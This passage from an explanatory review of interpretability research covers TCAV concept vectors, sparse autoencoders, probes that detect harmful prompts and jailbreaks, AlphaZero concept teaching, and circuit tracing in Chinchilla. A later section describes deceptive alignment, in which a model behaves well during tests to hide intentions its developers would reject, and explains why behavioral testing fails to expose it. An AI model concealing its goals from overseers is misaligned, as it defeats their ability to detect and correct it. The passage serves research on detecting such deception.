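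Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the two photo collections differ too much in content. Dogs appear in 12% of the photos in one and 0.5% in the other. Two perpendicular vectors can still produce the same TCAV score, so the result doesn't show that published scores are wrong. But readers can infer little about a CAV's direction from its name unless they also know which photos were used to create it. The researchers recommend using photos that resemble the network's training data.

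They also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the labels they are supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" relied on toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, each of which was harder to detect than the bathroom. A network that recognizes bathrooms easily but showers poorly probably doesn't use showers to identify bathrooms.

The choice of layer matters less often. Nicolson and colleagues checked whether TCAV scores from different layers of a network trained on ImageNet agreed on the direction of a concept's influence. Their measure is 1 when all layers agree and 0 when they split evenly, and it averaged 0.87 across 16 concepts and 6 classes. In 14% of cases it was 0.5 or lower, so at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite direction from the rest. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) reports that its alternative to the CAV is typically more consistent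 across layers, though not perfectly.

Someone can also tamper with the concept photos. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2022), Brown and Kvinge changed them by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels per color value, to move their activations toward the average for honeycomb textures. The resulting "corgi" CAV made corgis appear important to the label "honeycomb". They also made stripes look much less important for zebras. Their score, which averages the size of the derivatives, fell from above 0.6 to 0.44 or less in each of the four layers they tested. Photos altered to mislead TCAV on GoogLeNet also misled it on two networks of different designs.

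Random noise in the concept photos also changed TCAV's scores. For most users this is more worrying than deliberate tampering, since few have an adversary with access to their photos.

### A concept that the network ignores

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, showed that TCAV can give a perfect score to a concept that has no effect. Been Kim was a co-author, and Goyal did part of the work as an intern at Google Brain. The team trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the vertical bars were green and 90% of the horizontal bars were red. Recoloring a bar never changed the network's answer, which showed that it had learned to ignore color, yet TCAV scored the color concept at 1.0. When the colors were balanced, TCAV correctly found no influence.

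This can happen in a layer with just two units. Suppose the first responds to green and the second to vertical bars, and the network uses only the second, so the gradient of the "vertical" logit is (0, 1). If most green examples are also vertical, a classifier that separates green from red may put a little weight on the second unit. If the resulting CAV is (0.95, 0.31), the derivative along it is 0.31 for every image. TCAV counts only the sign of the derivative, so this small weight is enough to give green a score of 1.0.

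Nicolson and colleagues found the same problem with artificial pictures of colored, patterned shapes. In one version of their dataset, only triangles could be red. TCAV then gave red a high score for the class "striped triangles", although the network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly and did not need color to do so.

Goyal and colleagues proposed measuring the causal effect of a concept instead:

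$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\big]$$

Here $f(I)$ is the network's output for image $I$, and $do(C=1)$ means producing the image with the concept present and everything else unchanged. For the bars, this means recoloring each one and averaging the change in output, which gives 0. The direct queries about the loan applicant's savings use the same idea.

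Changing one field of a loan application is easy, but replacing a male doctor in a photo with a woman in the same clothes and pose is not. For such cases, Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ only in the concept. They report that this estimated the concept's effect well on several datasets where they knew the true effect. They concede that the generator can learn the same correlation, for example by adding cars when asked for bicycles. *Cause and Effect* (2021) objects that the method requires either highly controllable data or a very accurate generator, and practitioners may have neither. Image generators have improved a lot since then, so this objection is probably weaker now, but someone still has to check that an edit changed only the concept.

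Other remedies reduce one problem but create another. In a skin cancer example, Nicolson and colleagues found that CAVs for medical signs were only 50% to 65% accurate when trained against random photos. Training them against photos without the sign raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%. But the vectors for opposite signs, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, became more similar to each other than to most other vectors, probably because they shared comparison photos.

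### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

An SAE doesn't depend on anyone's concept photos, but its sparsity penalty affects which features it finds. The "red triangle" feature shows composition, where the SAE merges concepts that a person would keep apart. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. If an SAE has features for "animal" and "zebra", it can use one fewer active feature by building the animal direction into "zebra" and leaving "animal" off whenever a zebra appears. Someone who uses the "animal" feature as a detector would then miss every zebra. In splitting, several narrow features divide up what a person regards as one concept, much as ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean separately.

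Smith and colleagues add that weak activations often don't fit a feature's label, and that features can be inactive on text that matches their description. Some features are active on more than a tenth of all tokens and seem to have no clear meaning. The L0 penalty does little to prevent this, because it is the same for ten features that are each active on 2% of tokens as for one that is active on 20% and nine that are never active. The team added a term that grows with the square of a feature's frequency, which removed most of these features with a small loss in reconstruction.

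High-frequency features also distort the usual quality score, which is the average interpretability of an SAE's features. An SAE could have a very high average if most of its features represented particular pairs of words, which are easy to label, even if a few features that nobody understands did the reconstruction. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each feature by how often it is active.

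Some of these faults are fixable. Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope 2 with the Matryoshka technique, which changes the training loss and has reduced absorption and composition. Other faults may be harder to fix. In the experiment on artificial data, for example, most SAEs recovered fewer than a tenth of the true directions. Nobody has a list of the true directions in a real language model, or knows whether such a list exists.

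### Detecting harmful requests

Without such a list, Smith and colleagues judged SAEs by whether they helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests from the activations of a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, which is a practical task.

The team trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts, which included harmful requests with and without jailbreaks (wording meant to trick a model into complying). Some harmless prompts contained harmful text, such as a request to count the words in it, so a detector couldn't rely on alarming words alone. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training set. The team expected SAEs to have an advantage here, because a detector built from a few meaningful internal features should have less room to learn accidental patterns in the training prompts.

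An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts, on a scale where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. A combination of about 20 features fit it and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The researchers tested whether the SAEs were losing information by training linear probes on the reconstructed activations $\hat{a}$ instead of the originals. The table shows how much the score dropped.

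| SAE | Training prompts | Similar prompts | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar prompts, almost nothing was lost. The damage appeared on unfamiliar ones, the situation that matters most for catching misuse.

This is strong evidence about one concept in one model. It is more credible because the team had put a lot of work into SAEs, and an earlier Google DeepMind update named scaling them to larger models as one of its two main goals. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell why SAEs did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or the SAEs may have missed the concepts it depends on.

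The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in an early version of the data. A feature for question marks separated the two classes very well because the harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before training the linear probe, so the SAEs contributed to its nearly perfect score.

### Other comparisons

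*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison. It tested probes built on SAE features across many datasets in difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabeled training data. SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but the researchers found no design that consistently improved a toolkit of ordinary methods when added to it. This is a sensible test because someone with a real problem can try several methods and keep the best.

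One SAE feature classified sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical about as accurately as the dataset's labels, because so many of the labels were wrong. But simpler methods, such as looking at the texts that most strongly activate a linear probe, could also find bad labels and misleading patterns. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team recalls being "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" several times, until a stronger competing method erased the gain. Two of its members, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also worked on the harmful-intent study, so the two negative results aren't fully independent.

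Smith and colleagues summarize several others:

- Anthropic researchers found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse related to biology. They took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread out. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that this approach doesn't consistently beat probes that learn which tokens to attend to.
- Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, found that linear probes outperformed SAE probes at detecting deceptive behavior.
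- Wu and colleagues obtained negative results for SAEs on steering, and Farrell and colleagues on making a model forget information.
- Karvonen and colleagues found that switching off SAE features was better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) when labeled data was scarce. This is an easy concept for an SAE to isolate.

Overall, the evidence is good that people who already have a concept and labeled examples should start with a linear probe.

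### Was it a fair test?

Sam Marks, who has used SAEs to remove gender bias from a classifier, disagreed with the DeepMind team's conclusion. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce detectors that generalize better than an ordinary probe. He thought the experiment tested whether simple combinations of concepts generalize well, which isn't a claim about SAEs. A member of the DeepMind team replied that SAEs have to prove useful on tasks people care about, and that such a large gap suggests the SAEs missed the right concepts.

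The reply is convincing if the aim is to build a detector. Marks is right that the result is weak evidence about other uses. He thinks the most valuable use is correcting a model when nobody has data that isolates the problem. For example, his team had a classifier of people's biographies that relied on gender, and they removed the gender features without using any gender labels. Simply deleting gendered words later proved to work well too, and he accepts that this is a reason to be less confident.

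Another participant in the discussion with Marks raised an objection that fits Kim's view of machine concepts. The benchmark defines harmful intent in human terms, and a probe trained on human labels will find the best match to them. An SAE might instead find a slightly different distinction that the model itself makes, and would then score worse than the probe on the benchmark despite describing the model more faithfully. The experiment neither supports this explanation nor rules it out.

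### Directions for detecting and for steering

The direction that TCAV takes from a linear classifier has reappeared in language models under other names. Researchers who train a linear probe for harmful intent obtain the same kind of vector as a CAV. Researchers who add such a vector to a model's activations call it a steering vector, and they often compute it as a difference of averages:

$$v = \text{mean}(a \mid \text{concept present}) - \text{mean}(a \mid \text{concept absent})$$

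In a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic subtracted a vector of this kind. Steering vectors resemble TCAV's vectors but don't necessarily descend from them, since linear probes are older than both.

The best vector for detecting a concept may not be the best one for adding it. In the earlier example, one sensor records signal plus noise and the other records only the noise. The best detector subtracts the second reading from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But the signal raises only the first reading, so the difference between the average readings with and without it points along (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) would also change the second reading, which the signal does not affect.

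This affects TCAV as well, because a CAV is the direction a detector uses. If a network's output depends only on the second reading and falls as that reading rises, the derivative along (1, −1) is positive for every input, so TCAV would return a score of 1.0 for a signal that has no effect on the output. Another commenter in the same discussion described informal experiments consistent with this reasoning, in which linear probes classified well but steered poorly, while the difference of averages did both well.

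### Experiments that would separate the two approaches

Comparisons of detectors don't measure how well SAEs find problems that nobody has thought of. A trial with planted faults, like the one suggested for the retinal classifier, could measure this in a language model. One group would get an SAE, another a linear probe with the texts that activate it most, and a third only the data and a language model to help search it. Some of the planted patterns should be undetectable from individual words, because deleting or searching for words has worked as well as SAEs on easier patterns. Each suspected pattern would then need a causal test on edited inputs, which would also show when the model represents a concept but doesn't use it.

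To address the objection about human labels, researchers could try to predict which prompts the model will refuse, rather than which prompts people consider harmful. They could compare predictions from a few SAE features with those from a probe trained on people's labels. If the SAE features predicted refusals better, they would probably be closer to the distinction the model uses. The comparison should include a probe trained on the model's past refusals, which is the simplest way to predict new ones. If that probe predicted refusals better than the SAE features, the remaining argument for SAEs would be that people can learn something from named features that they can't learn from a single unexplained direction.

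## Can people learn concepts that only the machine has?

People might learn something from an unexplained direction inside a network if they can study what it does in practice. Been Kim and her colleagues tried this with the chess program AlphaZero, which plays better than any person. They looked for directions representing ideas missing from human chess, made puzzles from them and gave the puzzles to four grandmasters.

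An earlier study, which came out as a preprint in November 2021, had tested whether AlphaZero has human chess concepts at all.

### Human concepts in a self-taught program

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search uses these outputs to explore lines of play and choose a move. AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, without using any human games.

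In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) investigated how much human chess knowledge the network had acquired on its own. They wrote each concept as a function that assigns a number to a position. One function returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others come from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and cover things like king safety. The researchers added 116 functions of their own.

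They then trained a linear probe for every concept, at every layer and at successive stages of AlphaZero's training. They trained each probe on 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games, usually 100,000, and tested it on 30,000 others. They also trained probes on the raw position and on an untrained network to see how much a probe could achieve without anything AlphaZero had learned, and these usually did badly.

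For many concepts, accuracy stayed low for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, it rose over roughly the first ten of 20 layers and then leveled off.

To see which concepts matter to AlphaZero's estimate of the result, the researchers tried to predict that estimate from the concepts alone:

$$\hat v(x) = \tanh\big(w\cdot c(x) + b\big)$$

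In the simplest version, $c(x)$ lists how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one player has than the other, and $\tanh$ keeps the result between −1 and 1. After 128,000 steps, the weights $w$ came close to the piece values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth nine pawns. With Stockfish's broader concepts, material and space began to matter after 2,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility began to matter after 8,000 and became substantially more important from 32,000.

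Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before he had seen these results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps valued material poorly, the one at 32,000 valued it well, and the one at 64,000 was better mainly at king safety. His assessment matches the order in which the concepts appeared, and the two support each other because they came from different methods.

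AlphaZero began with all 20 possible first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down, while recorded human play began with an overwhelming preference for one move and broadened over five centuries. Separate training runs also came to prefer different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening, two runs gave about 90% of the probability to one reply, and two others gave 86% to 89% to a different one. A concept from one run may therefore be partly specific to that run.

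### What the probes left unexplained

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show correlation, not causation. For example, probes could read Stockfish's score for imbalances between the two sides' pieces from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer before the outputs. The score also contributed almost nothing to the estimated result, so the network apparently made little use of it.

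The probes could find only concepts on the researchers' list. Their accuracy leveled off halfway through the network, so the later layers were either choosing moves or computing something the list didn't cover. When the team split the activations into parts without using labels, it couldn't explain most of those from the later layers.

McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In all 12 of those where the probe rated White more highly than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. They suspect that AlphaZero's network looks slightly ahead, which Stockfish does in its search instead. High average accuracy may therefore hide a difference between the human concept and the nearest machine concept.

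### Turning preferred moves into a concept

Six months after the merger, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for concepts that machines have and humans don't, the region marked M − H in Kim's diagram. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant.

A linear probe needs people to label examples. Schut and colleagues took their labels from AlphaZero's search instead. In any position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it rejects. The researchers assumed that some concept explains the preference and that it appears as a direction in the network's activations. If $z_t^+$ stands for the activations at step $t$ of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ for those at step $t$ of a rejected line, the concept vector $v$ solves

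$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t$$

Here $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, and keeping it small gives a vector that uses few units. The formula as printed is incomplete, because a vector of zeros meets every condition and has the smallest possible sum. The software presumably also requires a minimum gap between the two sides.

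Suppose a layer has three units, and the gap between the preferred and rejected lines has to be at least 1 at each step. At the first step, the activations are (2, 1, 0) on the preferred line and (1, 1, 0) on the rejected one. At the second, they are (3, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1). The vector (1, 0, 0) gives gaps of 1 and 2. No vector with a smaller sum of absolute values works, so the concept is whatever the first unit responds to.

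A plan may also aim to avoid something, such as losing a piece, and the researchers reversed the inequality for those cases. They left out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated nearly equal, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary. They also added rejected lines that branch off later in the game to narrow down the possible vectors.

The researchers first tested the method on concepts that people already know. Vectors for the presence of a piece met the conditions on 95% to 99% of new positions, depending on the layer, and often needed only about ten examples. Vectors for Stockfish's concepts met them on 73% to 77%. The researchers also shifted AlphaZero's activations toward the vector for a strategic theme, such as placing a knight on a strong square, and AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on that theme. In her thesis, Schut treats checking that a concept influences the model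 as a separate stage, between finding the concept and translating it for people. The puzzle test used familiar themes, so it supports the method more than any particular new concept.

### Filtering for new and teachable concepts

To find the new concepts, the researchers collected 3,974 positions from AlphaZero's games in which the final network and a slightly weaker earlier version preferred different moves. AlphaZero probably learned the better move in such a position late in training. Most of the resulting vectors were useless because they fit only one position or represented something already known, so the researchers applied two filters.

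The first stage tested whether each concept could be taught. For each concept, the researchers took positions where the concept's vector explained AlphaZero's plan and called them prototypes. The student was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved significantly less. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

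The second filter was novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from human games and as many from AlphaZero's games through the network, and derived a set of basis vectors from each. They then compared how well $k$ vectors from each set could reconstruct a concept:

$$\text{novelty}_k(v) = \min_\beta \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^k \beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_\gamma \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^k \gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\rVert^2$$

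Suppose the concept is (0.6, 0.8), the human games supply only the direction (1, 0), and AlphaZero's games supply only (0, 1). The errors are then 0.64 and 0.36, so the novelty is 0.28. A concept passed if its novelty was positive for every $k$ they tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates survived both filters.

The novelty score measures what is rare in a sample of human games, which may include ideas that grandmasters understand but seldom get to use. As further evidence that M − H exists, the researchers report that AlphaZero's games filled more dimensions of one late layer than human games did, 8,269 against 7,857. That is suggestive, but the network trained on its own games and may simply represent the kinds of position found in them in more detail.

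### Four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all held world titles. Kramnik had also co-written the 2022 study, so he already knew AlphaZero's play well.

Before choosing puzzles, the researchers dropped positions where AlphaZero's evaluation was unreliable or where the solution was already known from endgame databases. Of the remaining positions, they kept only those where the final network and the weaker version again disagreed. They didn't require the best move to be much better than the second best, because that would have favored short tactical puzzles over strategic ones.

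Each player worked at home on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

1. For two hours, the player chose moves in the first set of positions and wrote down their reasoning.
2. For one hour, the player studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines and some alternatives.
3. For two hours, the player solved new positions for the same concepts.

The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random. They never told the players which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave the wrong reason for it. The researchers reported the results without identifying the players.

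| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +6 points |

The last row contains a mistake. Seven out of 15 would be a gain of 9 points, while 7 out of 16 gives the reported gain of 6 and matches the percentages in the preprint.

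### The ideas in the puzzles

One player went from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4 on a concept that combines better placement of one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one of the first puzzles, the player moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moved it to g5, inviting Black to chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance has weakened the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the pawn on h6.

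After the lesson, the same player found AlphaZero's move in a new position, a bishop move that forces a black rook into passive defense before White starts playing on the other side of the board.

Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. The player who studied it found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one, which advanced a pawn on the edge of the board without trying to win back the pawn it had lost. The player thought Black could keep the extra pawn by moving a rook to c5, but AlphaZero evaluated the rook as misplaced there.

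The players called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural". But one player, who had preferred a bishop sacrifice, judged AlphaZero's quiet pawn move to be strong and still "within [the] human perspective". These comments suggest that the concepts differ from human ones mostly in when and how they combine known ideas. Schut and colleagues largely agree, and think AlphaZero has fewer fixed assumptions about which ideas belong in which positions.

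In one puzzle, AlphaZero chose a pawn move that forces an immediate draw. The player called this "practically definitely a wrong move", because other moves also draw without risk and leave a human opponent chances to go wrong. AlphaZero's training gave it no reason to distinguish between a simple draw and a difficult one. A higher score in this study therefore means closer agreement with AlphaZero, which usually but not always means better chess.

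### Did they learn the concepts?

The four players together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 or 52 after it. The revised version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), adds a breakdown by concept. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept (standard error 0.12), which the paper reports as statistically significant.

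That standard error looks too small. Calculated in the usual way, it can't be below about 0.32 for eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles. At that minimum, the average is still 2.7 standard errors above zero. The evidence is weaker in a cruder test that looks only at whether each concept went up or down. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen about 11% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but the paper's figures make it look more certain than it is.

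The cause of the improvement is harder to establish. The players can't have remembered the answers, because the later positions were new. But they had just spent an hour on AlphaZero's solutions and may have learned something more general, such as to consider quiet moves or to worry less about material. The researchers raise this possibility but argue that players at this level routinely look for non-obvious ideas and are therefore harder to prime than weaker players.

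The reply is partly convincing, but priming isn't the only alternative explanation. A strong player could also work out AlphaZero's style from a dozen examples without learning any one concept. This kind of general learning happened in the experiment with student networks, where students taught with one concept's prototypes also improved on random positions, though by less. Unlike that experiment, the one with grandmasters had no control group, so nobody knows how much the players would have gained from an hour with AlphaZero's solutions to random positions.

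It is even less certain that the concept vectors helped. People had already learned from AlphaZero without them. In *Game Changer* (2019), Sadler and Regan studied AlphaZero's games and picked out patterns such as its tendency to advance pawns at the edges of the board. Schut and colleagues mention the book but object that its method looks at the machine through human concepts. Still, a player who read it might have done equally well in the third phase.

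A better design wouldn't need more world champions, who would be hard to recruit. Two players could each study a different two of four concepts and then take a test on all four. If they improved only on the concepts they had studied, general learning and familiarity with AlphaZero's style would be poor explanations for the gains. A second test some weeks later would show whether the learning lasted.

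The preprint called the result an important first milestone in advancing human knowledge. The 2025 version is more cautious, saying that the study "should only be seen as a proof of concept" and that firm conclusions need a larger study. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim cited the work as evidence that people can learn alien concepts, but it better supports the more modest claim that top players can learn to anticipate a stronger machine's choices in unfamiliar positions.

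### Beyond chess

Schut and colleagues suggested letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero during the lesson, so that its replies would show them why their ideas fail. That would bring the lesson closer to the chess tutor that Kim and others later proposed. The neologism experiments contrast preferred and rejected answers, much as the chess study contrasts lines of play, but they name the resulting concept instead of relying on examples.

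The grandmasters did not need names for the concepts, because experts can generalize from a few well-chosen positions. Schut and colleagues expect that other domains may require a new language and that less expert learners may need to be taught differently.

Chess also makes it easier to tell whether a machine's concept is worth learning. Researchers can play a position out many times and count the wins, as Schut and colleagues did to check AlphaZero's evaluations before using a puzzle. The team hopes that doctors will learn from diagnostic systems in the same way, but a doctor can't replay a patient's illness to see whether the machine's idea was better.

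## Does understanding a model require tracing its circuits?

The grandmasters got better at anticipating AlphaZero although nobody traced how its network computes a move. For Been Kim's purposes, that is progress because people learned something from the machine. Circuit-style researchers want more, because a person can learn to predict a program's choices without knowing what produces them. The difference between predicting a model's choices and knowing what produces them matters most when the model may be misleading the people who use it.

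### The case for tracing mechanisms

Lieberum, Rahtz, Nanda and others on DeepMind's circuit-style team studied a large language model in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). They gave deceptive alignment as one reason to study mechanisms. A deceptively aligned model behaves well on purpose, to hide intentions that its developers would reject.

Bayes' rule shows why testing behavior may not expose such a model:

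$$\frac{P(\text{deceptive}\mid\text{passes})}{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{passes})} = \frac{P(\text{passes}\mid\text{deceptive})}{P(\text{passes}\mid\text{honest})}\times\frac{P(\text{deceptive})}{P(\text{honest})}$$

If a deceptive model passes the tests as reliably as an honest one, passing them doesn't change the odds that a model is deceptive. A developer who thought there was a 1% chance of deception before testing should still think so after a thousand passed tests. The two models' internal computations might differ even when their answers are the same.

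In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a researcher at OpenAI compared understanding a model to fixing software. A programmer who prints a few values at a time learns little from each attempt and can form a misleading picture of the fault. A debugger shows what the program is doing as it runs and can expose several wrong assumptions at once. The researcher also expects future AI systems to look very different from current ones. Someone who knows why a safety technique works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

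These arguments show that knowing a model's mechanisms would be valuable, but not that anyone needs a complete account of them. One reliable internal sign of deception would be enough to catch a deceptive model, and a linear probe might find it without anyone tracing a circuit. But nobody can confirm that the sign is reliable without examples of real deception to test it on.

### The case against an exhaustive map

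Hewitt and colleagues reject the idea that a comprehensive map of a model's internal features and circuits would solve interpretability. One reason is that larger models have more features and circuits to map. Another is that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, and the map was not enough to give them a meaningful understanding of how the system works.

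The worm is a weaker example than it seems, because its wiring diagram shows which nerve cells connect but much less about how each cell responds to its signals. In a neural network, by contrast, researchers have every weight, can record every activation, and can change any of them and rerun the network. The worm does show that a list of parts and connections isn't an explanation, but few researchers who study circuits would dispute that.

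Hewitt and colleagues also argue that no level of detail is obviously the right one. Someone could describe a network by its layers, its circuits, its individual units, its source code, the compiled code, the silicon chip or the chip's atoms. Describing it atom by atom would be absurd, so everyone leaves out some detail, and in science this is often an advantage. They add that taking a network apart doesn't account for what people can learn. A component may be real but too far from anything a person knows to be useful.

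Circuit-style researchers also want higher-level descriptions, but they expect to build them from the bottom up. According to an essay on Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for circuit-style research, early work on image classifiers found many larger patterns, including arrangements that recur throughout a network, but superposition has made such patterns much harder to find in language models. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether to seek higher-level descriptions than about whether researchers must work out the details first.

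### Tracing a multiple-choice answer

Lieberum and colleagues tested how well the bottom-up approach works in a large model, Chinchilla. It has 70 billion weights, about 600 times as many as the version of GPT-2 in which Conmy and others had traced a circuit the year before.

The task was to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. The model has to identify the right answer and give its letter. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time. A version with 7 billion weights got 26%, barely better than guessing, but 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers instead. It seems to have been able to identify some answers but not link them to their letters. Lieberum and colleagues studied only this linking step, on six subjects in which Chinchilla did well.

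In a language model, each component adds its output to a running total, from which the last layer computes the logits. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP, a block of ordinary units that processes each token separately. That makes 5,200 components. Apart from a scaling factor $R$, the effect of each one on the logits simply adds up. For a component with output $f$, the direct effect on letter $k$ is

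$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{R}\Big(u_k\cdot f - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j\in\{A,B,C,D\}} u_j\cdot f\Big)$$

where $u_k$ is the vector that turns the running total into the logit for $k$. The formula subtracts the average because raising all four logits equally doesn't favor any answer. If a component adds 3, 1, 1 and −1 to the logits for A, B, C and D, the average is 1 and its direct effect on A is 2.

Forty-five components, fewer than 1% of the total, supplied 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. The researchers used activation patching to check that these components mattered. They ran the model on one question but replaced the 45 components' outputs with those from a second question, which had a different correct letter. The model then mostly gave the second question's letter, with nearly its usual accuracy.

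The most interesting components were the "correct letter" heads. At the end of the prompt, these attention heads attend to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output. They depend on other heads that bring information forward from the text of that answer.

### Where the explanation broke down

Finding these heads was easier than explaining how they recognize the right label. An attention head compares a vector for the current token, the query, with a vector for each earlier token, the key, and attends most where the two match. Lieberum and colleagues showed that three dimensions of these vectors were enough for the correct letter heads to work as well as before. They guessed that the dimensions encode a label's place in a list, such as "second item", and tested this by changing the prompts:

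- Different punctuation between the answers, or no introductory sentence, made no significant difference.
- With random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss, the study's measure of how well the model predicts the right label.
- With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, and Chinchilla itself did the task poorly.

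The heads apparently combine a general representation of position with something specific to the labels A, B, C and D. The researchers summarized what the heads do in a few lines of code, but warned that its variable names are only approximately right. They expect the mismatch between the code and the heads to matter for unusual inputs, such as a question with the labels 1, 2, C and D.

When the researchers patched components one at a time, the two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which the team also could not explain satisfactorily. Later parts of the network may compensate for a change, in which case patching shows how the network reacts to damage as well as how it normally works.

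The study is good evidence that researchers can locate the parts responsible for a simple step in a large model. It is less encouraging for catching deception, because the account worked best on ordinary questions and worst on unusual ones, and a deceptive model would be most dangerous in unusual situations. The account also doesn't explain how Chinchilla knows the answers.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

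A few months before the merger, Hase, Bansal, Kim and Ghandeharioun (2023) tested at Google the expectation that knowing where a model stores something helps people change it. Their paper, *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used causal tracing, a method for finding the layers that carry a fact.

Causal tracing starts with a sentence that the model completes correctly, such as one saying that the Space Needle is in the city of Seattle. The researchers add noise to the words "The Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then run the noisy version again, but restore the original activations at one group of layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

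$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.461/0.922, or 0.5.

The editing method ROME changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new answer. Its designers chose an early-to-middle layer because causal tracing located facts there on average. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers. Many of the facts seemed to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, where such edits work well, but ROME still changed them successfully.

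At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. In a statistical model, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures alone might exaggerate the failure. ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left tracing little variation to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Even when they designed the editing task to resemble causal tracing, ignoring the tracing results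 and editing an early-to-middle layer worked better.

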